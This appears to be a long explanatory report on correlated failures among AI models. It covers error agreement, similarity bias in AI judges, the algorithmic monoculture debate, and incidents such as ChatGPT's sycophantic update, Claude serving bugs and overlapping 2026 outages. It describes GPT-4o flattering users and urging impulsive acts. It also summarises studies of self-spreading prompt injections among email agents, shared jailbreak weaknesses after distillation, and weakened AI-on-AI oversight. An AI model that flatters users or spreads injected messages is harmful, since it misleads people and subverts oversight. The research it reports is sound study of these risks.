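On Hugging Face, every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict, and on HELM 97.5% of pairs did. Models from the same company agreed more than others, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. On HELM, accuracy made a larger difference than sharing a company. For two models from different companies, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 74% agreement if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

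A few pairs of models were almost identical. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and on those questions they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these mistakes.

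These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often two models are wrong together. Both the rate of joint errors and the share of them on which the models agree matter to someone who compares two models' answers to catch errors. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on 1.3%. If they agreed on 60% of their joint errors, they would give the same wrong answer on 2.4% of questions. If they were also wrong together on 12% of questions, that figure would rise to 7.2%, and comparing their answers would miss more than a third of each model's mistakes.

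Some of the agreement among accurate models may come from mistakes in the exams. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer count as making the same error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also considers how confident the models are. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, and calculate it in three steps:

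1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the results. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. Calculate the agreement to expect from two unrelated models that give the right answer the same average probability and divide the rest evenly among the wrong options. This is the chance agreement.
3. CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

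A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the highest possible value. For example, two models that always put 100% probability on one option and are right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that a company's slightly altered copies of one model would not distort the result. The more accurate models were more alike on both exams. Both this study and the one by Kim and colleagues used models older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the exact figures may have changed.

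Exams with fixed options are a narrow test, and Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested forecasting instead. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, not from people answering the same questions.

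This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered about 50% would both have an error of about −0.5 when an event happened and +0.5 when it did not, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even if they had no contact with each other. The three models were much less accurate than the human crowd on the same forecasting site, so uninformed forecasts may account for much of the correlation.

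### AI models that mark other models' answers

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, because there are too many answers for people to read. This check is weaker when the two models make the same mistakes, since a grader that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to mark it as correct.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

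For example, one judge was a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a larger Meta model's, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Meta's model).

Kim and colleagues used each company's most accurate model on HELM as a judge. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot recognise a right answer to a question it would get wrong. Choosing a judge from another company therefore removes only part of the bias.

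Differences between models can be useful in training too. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones and found that a larger model improved more when the two had made different mistakes. The effect was much weaker, though still significant, after they controlled for the gap in accuracy.

### Hard questions or shared weaknesses?

Nikhil Garg, one of Kim's co-authors, later criticized these measurements in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, written with Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan. The paper argues that both studies account for how accurate the models are but not for how hard each question is. Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about separately written programs in 1985.

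Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that difficulty could matter and that some wrong options may be closer to the truth than others.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan used a method that psychologists developed for analysing exams, called item response theory. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers correctly is

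P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. They estimated θ, d and a from the leaderboard results, then checked whether the models agreed more than the formula predicted. They treated each answer option as a separate item so that the formula could also account for unusually tempting wrong options.

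This addition removed much of the excess agreement. For some pairs of models on HELM, the correlation went from strongly positive to slightly negative, meaning the models agreed less than the formula predicted.

However, the method can also hide shared weaknesses, because it infers difficulty from the models' own results. If all the models in a study are near copies of one another, nearly all of them will succeed or nearly all will fail on each question. The method then rates every question as very easy or very hard, which makes the copies appear independent.

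Jo, Garg and Raghavan showed that the excess correlation measured between models depends on which other models are included in the analysis. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have similar designs and training, they found almost no excess correlation. As they added models from other companies, excess correlation appeared among the OpenAI models, although those models' answers had not changed. The same thing happened with 40 simpler programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers expected these programs to be alike because all 40 used the same method.

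The HELM data therefore cannot show why its models fail together. They may do so only on questions that would be hard for any model. Or they may share weaknesses, and HELM may include too few unusual models to show that other systems can easily answer the same questions.

The Hugging Face data is more informative because it covers a wider range of developers. Its models formed two groups that seemed to follow the models' origins, such as who made them and which earlier models they came from. The groups did not match differences in overall accuracy or in skill at particular subjects. Jo, Garg and Raghavan conclude that there is some monoculture among these models.

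More data alone would not end the argument. Jo, Garg and Raghavan prove that a flexible enough formula can make any pattern of answers look independent, so researchers have to decide in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as normal. They could compare models with people instead, but would then have to decide which people. Jo, Garg and Raghavan recommend choosing a wide range of models and questions, testing several reasonable baselines, and investigating any disagreement between the results.

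A backup model does not help on an input where both models fail, whether the question is hard or the models have learned the same error. The cause matters when deciding what to do next. A model with different training may avoid a learned error, but adding another model will not help much if the question is hard for every model.

### How much does another model add?

Adding models to a group reduces the group's errors only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit with models that traded shares.

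They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied in the share's price, its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and they averaged its answers. Any sensible trader would buy an underpriced share, so they subtracted the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and true value. They then compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

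Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals. A pair's average score on a general knowledge and reasoning exam explained 58% of the variation in this correlation across pairs, in an analysis that also included whether the two models came from the same company, which had no significant effect.

Ross and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that buying models from more companies does not address the main cause of the correlation. Their list has two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs out of 21. Kim and colleagues, who studied far more models, did find a same-company effect in both leaderboards. The 21 pairs are also less informative than 21 independent measurements, because each model appears in six of them. If weaker models answer less consistently, that alone would lower their correlations.

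The limit on averaging follows from a standard formula. Suppose we average N models. Let σ² be the variance of one model's leftover behaviour, which measures how widely it scatters, and let ρ be the average correlation between two models.

1. The variance of the average is the sum of all the models' variances and covariances, divided by N².
2. There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ².
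3. Dividing and rearranging gives:

Variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second does not depend on N, so it sets a floor on the variance however many similar models are added. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48.

| Models averaged | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if the models were independent |
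|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 4 | 0.0128 | 0.0053 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Two independent models would do about as well as any number of these correlated ones. Going from one model to four removes about three-quarters of the variance that averaging can remove.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for a single share over 100 rounds. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were AI models and the others bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, having more of them kept the price closer to the true value, because they all bought when the share was cheap and sold when it was expensive.

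The result reversed when every AI trader received the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

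This experiment shows that copies of a model can go from stabilising a market to harming it when they all receive the same bad information. It does not show that a mixture of models would have been safer, because each simulated market used only one model at a time. Ross and colleagues also built the common trigger into the test by sending the false messages to every AI trader in every round. A real market has many shares, and its traders read different things and can change their strategies.

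### Shared data and shared teachers

Machine learning theory suggests why separately trained models might have the same weakness. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold distinguish errors caused by the training data from errors caused by chance events during training. Retraining a model on the same data may fix an error caused by chance, but it will probably reproduce an error caused by the data.

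Their main example is a small group of qualified people who are missing from the data. Suppose the group makes up 0.1% of the population and the developer collects a random sample of 1,000 people. The chance that the sample includes nobody from the group is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. With a sample of 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%. If the group is missing, all models trained on the sample lack data about the group and may wrongly reject its members.

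Training models on separate datasets protects better against shared errors. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a certain case wrong, three models trained on independent samples will all get it wrong only 0.1% of the time. But large language models learn from much of the same public text, so they are probably closer to sharing one sample than to having three independent ones.

Distillation links models more directly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues studied how it affects deliberate attacks. They defined a pool's "systemic adversarial robustness" as the smallest number of different hostile inputs that together defeat a chosen share of its models, divided by the number of models in the pool.

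Suppose that one input defeats three models in a pool of four and a second input defeats the fourth. An attacker needs two inputs to defeat the whole pool, so the pool's score is 2/4, or 0.5. The score would be 1 if each model took a different input to defeat, and 0.25 if one input defeated all four. Two pools can therefore have very different scores even if their models are equally easy to defeat individually.

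Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured two pools of language models before and after training them on the outputs of a common teacher. The teacher was first DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then Anthropic's Claude Opus. They counted a model as defeated when it complied with a harmful request. The table gives the average number of inputs they needed to defeat every model in a pool.

| Pool | Before | After learning from DeepSeek-R1 | After also learning from Claude Opus |
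|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Each round of training reduced the number. The drop was larger in the first round for the pool of eight (about 25%) and in the second for the pool of six (about 44%). The counts are upper estimates, because the exact minimum is too hard to calculate and a better search might find a smaller set.

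Further training may make each model easier to defeat regardless of its teacher, which could explain part of the decline. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues examined this possibility in a third pool, of ten small models. The score for defeating 85% of the pool fell by 15%, while the models' average resistance to attack fell by only 5%. This suggests that the models' weaknesses were becoming more alike as well as more numerous. A stronger test would compare models that all had the same teacher with models that each had a different one.

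The pools contained only models whose weights anyone can download, so the results do not directly describe the closed models that most large companies use. The results also concern inputs designed to cause failure, and models that share a weakness to such inputs will not necessarily fail together on ordinary requests.

### The dispute over shared algorithms

The formal debate about shared algorithms began before most of these measurements existed, with Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms each hire one person, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own algorithm or with a shared one that is more accurate. The paper shows that both firms may prefer the shared algorithm yet hire worse people as a result.

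An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Only one of three applicants is outstanding. The shared algorithm ranks this person first 92% of the time and last otherwise. The two firms' own algorithms each rank this person first only 80% of the time, but they make their mistakes independently. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | The other firm uses the shared algorithm | The other firm uses its own |
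|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the shared algorithm | 46% | 55% |
| This firm uses its own | 43% | 48% |

Each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both choose it. Each then has a 46% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 48% if both had used their own algorithms. The applicant gets a job 92% of the time when the firms share an algorithm and 96% of the time when they use their own, because two independent algorithms rarely overlook the same person.

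Five years later, Raghavan wrote a partial defence of monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden. Besides their argument about the fixed number of jobs, they point out that people can miss out without being last on any list. An applicant who comes second at every firm gets no job if each firm has a different first choice. This is their answer to critics who might think a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole social group, because one algorithm could easily rank the group last but 90 different algorithms would be unlikely to all do so.

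They are also unconvinced that a shared algorithm gives people less control over their prospects. When firms use different algorithms, people who can send many applications have an advantage, and those people tend to be wealthier.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market using real CVs and job descriptions. All the firms were hiring for the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If every firm uses the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview, however many firms there are. If 20 firms choose independently and at random, only 0.3% get none. When 20 firms each used a different AI model, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but still left out many more people than independent choices would have.

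They then gave each firm one job to fill, which fixed the number of people who found work. Applicants who got a job were now more likely to get one they wanted if every firm used the same model, because favoured applicants could choose among many offers. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find work, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The firms, however, hired the best people when they used recent models from different companies. Among the arrangements with AI models, they did worst when they all used the same one.

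Hedden and Raghavan accept that this last kind of objection, about information, has some force, because several independent algorithms together provide more information than any one of them. They consider a related objection perhaps the strongest. If every firm relies on one ranking, a good applicant it underrates may never get a chance to prove it wrong, whereas separate algorithms give the applicant several chances.

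Their main reply is that firms could combine the algorithms into one. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, they compared a single shared algorithm, a separate algorithm for each firm, and a combined algorithm that averaged all the separate scores. The combined algorithm led to the best hires, the separate ones did almost as well, and the single shared algorithm did somewhat worse. They admit a combined system may be impractical to build, because somebody would have to repeat the work behind every separate algorithm.

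The simulation also assumed that the separate algorithms made independent errors. If their errors were as strongly correlated as those of the trading models, averaging would help much less. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate algorithms would also lose some of their advantage.

Firms also have some reason to avoid the worst outcomes on their own, because a firm gains an advantage by finding good applicants whom the shared algorithm overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much a hiring market can lose when firms make such choices selfishly, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. Hedden and Raghavan cite a similar result, that firms choosing freely always achieve at least half of the best possible outcome.

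Both sides of this debate discuss decisions such as hiring. Hedden and Raghavan think their argument extends to lending and college admissions, where money or places are also limited, but they leave medicine and criminal justice to later research. They say the argument fails for film awards, because every jury can choose the same actor.

The fixed number of places makes hiring relatively safe, but outages have no such constraint. The combined system could give every firm the pooled judgement of many models, but it would not help with outages either, because if the program that combined the models stopped, every firm would lose all of them at once.

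## What has gone wrong so far when many services shared an AI model?

The incidents that providers have explained most fully began with a change the provider had made, not with a rare input that exposed a weakness in the model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. That summer, faults in Anthropic's serving software degraded some of the answers from its Claude models. Neither service went down, and people kept getting replies that looked normal at first glance. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok also all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, and nobody has fully explained why.

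### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please its users. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and all of them started with the same default personality.

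The fault came from training. After a model has learned from text, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. This change and others had each looked like an improvement alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

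Before its release, the update did well on automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a kind of staged release, but it was badly suited to catching this fault. It measured whether users liked the answers, and users' preference for agreeable answers had helped cause the fault during training. CrowdStrike's file checker had a similar weakness, since it contained the same mistake it should have caught.

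By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Users had nothing to repair, because every copy of the model ran on OpenAI's servers. But the rollback could not undo anything people had done on the model's advice. OpenAI had expected the model update to be subtle and had not announced it, so users had no warning that they were talking to a different model.

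This was a common-cause failure, since one change directly altered every conversation. It may have affected only ChatGPT, though, and not the products that other companies had built on GPT-4o. The software developer Willison (2025) notes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that ChatGPT used its own custom version of the model.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can use the models through Anthropic or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. The models are meant to answer equally well everywhere, but each kind of chip needs its own adjustments to the serving software.

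Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how three faults in that software made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | What went wrong | Effect on answers | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Lower quality | Sonnet 4, from 5 August to 4 September |
| Stray characters | A wrong setting on TPU servers made very unlikely words look likely | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
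| Lost words | A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest next word from the choices | Lower quality | Haiku 3.5, late August to early September; probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

Misrouting was the largest fault. It sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong place until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic shared work among its servers greatly increased the number. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message misrouted.

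A model gives every possible next word a probability, and the serving software then picks one of the most likely. On TPUs, Anthropic found the most likely words with a faster, approximate method. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the program could rank different words first, and the most likely word could be dropped. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a problem of this kind. They removed it on 26 August 2025, believing that they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate method, so this attempt to improve the software triggered a latent defect.

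### Why the faults took weeks to find

Anthropic took 30 days to correct the misrouting. For most of that time it affected only one request in 125, and Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline that users were reporting. Its privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

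The bug that caused the lost words was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Users' reports did not point to one cause either, because three faults with different symptoms had overlapped. "Sticky" routing made this worse, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. If 16% of conversations went to the wrong servers and stayed there, about one user in six would have a bad conversation almost from start to finish, and the others would notice nothing. If the software had routed each message separately with the same 16% error rate, 97% of 20-message conversations would have contained at least one misrouted message, and users would have agreed much more about what was happening.

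Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic had no system for matching complaints to recent changes, and a routine adjustment to the servers was not an obvious cause. By then, developers were sharing examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, and some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately saving computing power. The company denied this. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), says detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs.

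### What three kinds of hardware changed

The variety of hardware and suppliers kept the faults from spreading further. Stray characters and lost words came from software for TPUs, and neither fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. Misrouting affected both, but on Bedrock it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, compared with the 16% in the worst hour. On Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004%. One commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News used Claude Code through Vertex AI and had never noticed a decline.

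Different chips are probably only part of the reason. The misrouting error sent requests to the wrong servers, and Anthropic's account does not link it to any kind of chip. Other companies run Bedrock and Vertex AI as separate services, and that separation may have protected their customers as much as the hardware did.

The same variety made the faults harder to diagnose. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Variety also adds to everyday work, because engineers have to check each change on every platform. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility was worth the slower development and worse customer experience. In 1980, by contrast, BBN had trouble on every switch but needed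 to write only one patch.

Serving one model on several kinds of chip resembles N-version programming, except that only the serving software varies. This gives some protection against compiler bugs but none against errors in the weights, which every platform shares.

### The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026

Something similar happened the next year. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces several weeks of complaints to three separate changes:

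- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long waits could make the program seem frozen. Users could turn it up again, but most kept the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a feature that was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later step. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
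- On 16 April, it added a standing instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at programming. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Only the 26 March bug was a programming error. Lowering the default was a deliberate trade-off that many users disliked. It shows that a default can produce correlated results even when everyone is free to change it.

The faults were in a layer that Claude Code shared with two other Anthropic products, above the model's weights and the software that computes its answers. Neither of these had changed, so companies that sent their own requests to the same models saw no decline.

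As in 2025, the changes affected different people on different schedules and together looked like a general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The reasoning bug had gone unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The instruction to keep answers short had gone through several weeks of testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop.

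Some customers noticed a much larger effect than the measured 3%. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The 3% figure covers only the instruction, which was in place for four days, so it does not measure how bad the other two changes were.

### Outages at a single provider

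Many outages have nothing to do with the model. On 24 June 2025, a mistaken routing rule at OpenAI sent requests to the wrong internal service. For 13 minutes, most requests failed on an interface that developers use to put OpenAI's chat models into their own products. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) says that removing the rule restored normal service.

An outage at Anthropic on 29 September 2026 was more complicated. Errors began at 14:00 UTC on Claude's website, in Claude Code and in the developer API. By 14:36 Anthropic had dealt with those errors, but a second problem was stopping many people from signing in or starting new conversations. Anthropic asked anyone still signed in not to sign out (*Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API*, 2026). People who had been signed out and couldn't sign back in couldn't use the model even if it was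 working.

### The morning of 3 September 2026

Four weeks earlier, three competing AI companies had overlapping outages. The table draws on their status pages and statements, as reported in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

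| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later; resolved by 16:55 | A "routing error" |

All three services had problems from at least 14:43 to 15:17. A business that used one of them with another as a backup could have found neither working properly.

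SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that runs Grok, was the only one of the three to connect its outage to a particular place, Memphis. It apologised to Grok's users and to unnamed "impacted compute partners". Musk promised corrective action, but the company did not disclose what had failed.

Anthropic is one of SpaceXAI's compute partners. It rents all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month. One failure in Memphis may have caused both Claude's and Grok's errors, but this is an inference from the fact that Claude's began within minutes of Grok's. Wired reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attributed its trouble to an external source.

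This theory has a problem too, because if Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running somewhere else. Constantin reports that SpaceX rented the building out because of problems using it for Grok, including slow connections to two other sites more than ten miles away. A single fault would therefore have had to affect more than one site, perhaps through a shared network or power supply. SpaceXAI may also have used "Memphis compute center" to mean several buildings. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok. Anthropic may have moved its work to other suppliers, which according to ITPro include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or it may have had a different problem.

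The link to OpenAI is weaker. Some people on X suggested that users who could not reach Claude or Grok went to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, because ChatGPT's trouble started 80 minutes after Claude's. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, and its June 2025 outage shows that such an error can stop a service without a rush of new users. A rush could conceivably have led to the error, for instance if engineers were redirecting traffic to cope with it, but OpenAI has not described anything like that.

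Google's Gemini may have been affected as well. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* cites a finding by the news site Ars Technica that complaints about Gemini and failures in outside programs that used it rose sharply between about 14:45 and 15:15 UTC, almost exactly when OpenAI's routing error was in effect. ChatGPT users may have moved to Gemini and slowed it down, or some people may have blamed the wrong service. Google recorded no incident. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds showed no broad failure, nor did Cloudflare, whose own outage had made ChatGPT hard to reach in November 2025.

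### Could the overlap have been a coincidence?

Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three services to go down at once. A rough calculation shows how unusual. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives their availability over 90 days as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, so they were down 0.36% and 0.6% of the time. If their failures had nothing to do with each other, both would be down together for

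0.0036 × 0.006 = 0.0000216

of the time, or about 11 minutes a year. The 34 minutes on 3 September is equal to three years of this. But these minutes would not arrive evenly. An average of 11 minutes a year could easily take the form of one half-hour overlap every three years, so a single overlap between ChatGPT and Claude is weak evidence that their failures were connected.

Adding Grok makes coincidence much harder to believe. If we assume that Grok is down 0.5% of the time and that all three services fail independently, a 34-minute overlap should happen about once in 600 years. But outages may be concentrated in American working hours, when many people use the services and engineers make changes. If all outages fell within a 40-hour working week, such an overlap should happen about once in 34 years for the three services and once in nine months for ChatGPT and Claude alone.

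Three unrelated failures are therefore unlikely but possible. If Claude and Grok failed for the same reason, only OpenAI's error has to be a coincidence, which is quite plausible.

As outages become more common, services should also be down at the same time by coincidence more often. If two independent services each fail twice as often, they will be down together four times as often. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that four major AI services had six disruption days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The figures come from Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, and a disruption day is one when complaints about a service exceed ten times their usual daily number. Some of the rise may come from growing use, because people who depend on a tool are quicker to report that it is down.

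### Can a fault pass from one AI system to another?

AT&T's switches failed one after another because each switch, as it recovered, sent its neighbours calls that could disable them. AI models could fail in this way only if other models read the output of a model that had gone wrong and that output made them go wrong too.

Ordinary use does not meet this condition, because a model handles each person's request separately. When ChatGPT flattered one user, its answer did not enter anyone else's conversation. Likewise, the stray Thai characters in one of Claude's answers did not corrupt its other answers.

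The separation is not quite complete, because servers save time by processing several requests together in a batch. The bug behind Claude's lost words appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the number of other people using a server could affect the quality of an answer. But the spoiled answer still went back only to its own user, so it could not spoil the next answer.

Training could also make a failure self-sustaining, over months instead of milliseconds. ChatGPT's users might have given a thumbs-up to many flattering answers, and OpenAI could have used those ratings to train a later version that flattered people even more. OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days, which left little time for such a loop to develop.

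Failures can spread more directly through AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Many agents read emails, shared files and messages from other agents, so one agent's output can become another's input. If a message causes an agent to do something harmful and to copy the message into what it sends out, the message can spread without further help from its author.

Researchers showed in 2024 that a malicious input could spread from one AI agent to another. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a self-spreading message and tested it in a laboratory on email assistants that used three models of the time. It made the assistants pass the message on and send spam or reveal personal data. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that talked in pairs. A specially made image placed in one agent's memory eventually affected almost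 all of them.

The number of affected agents grew exponentially. Since each agent talked to only one other at a time, the number could at most double with each round of conversations, so an image that started with one agent would need at least 20 rounds to reach a million. Gu and colleagues also found that the image dies out if agents recover quickly enough compared with the rate at which they pass it on, a threshold like the one in the simple model of AT&T's crash.

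These results are now old, and the models in them were far weaker than today's. Every agent in the large simulation also used the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so an image that worked on one was likely to work on all. The simulation shows how fast a fault could spread among agents that share a model and constantly talk to one another, but it gives little evidence of how often real agents meet these conditions.

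A made-up example shows how much the mix of models could matter. Suppose five other agents read each affected agent's message, and each has a 30% chance of obeying it and passing it on. One affected agent then leads to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 more on average, and the message spreads. If half the agents used a model that always ignored the message, the average would fall to 0.75 and the message would die out. But different models often share weaknesses. If agents using the second model obeyed the message 15% of the time, the average would be about 1.1, and the message would keep spreading.

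None of the 2025 and 2026 incidents described above spread this way. The faults reached people through a provider's own updates, routing or data centres.

AT&T's crash also happened without an attacker, unlike the spread of a self-copying message, which somebody has to design. An ordinary mistake could still spread between agents if they relied on it. Suppose one agent wrongly writes in a shared file that a customer has cancelled an order. A second agent reads this and stops the delivery, and a third sees that the delivery has stopped and refunds the customer. The second and third agents acted sensibly on what they read, but the original mistake is now harder to spot because the records agree.

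Restarting one of these agents might not help. If it read the same shared file again, it would pick up the same mistake, just as restarted ARPANET switches received the bad updates again from their neighbours.

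## Which ways of noticing a shared fault work for AI models?

Alarms for crashes, delays and overload work for AI models much as they did for telephone switches. They do not detect wrong answers, so to find them operators rely on test questions, human reviewers, users' complaints and comparisons with other models.

### Alarms on errors, delay and load

After the S3 outage of 2008, Amazon began to monitor the volume of messages between its servers. An AI service can use almost the same kind of monitoring, because a crashed or overloaded machine looks much the same whether it was routing calls or running a model.

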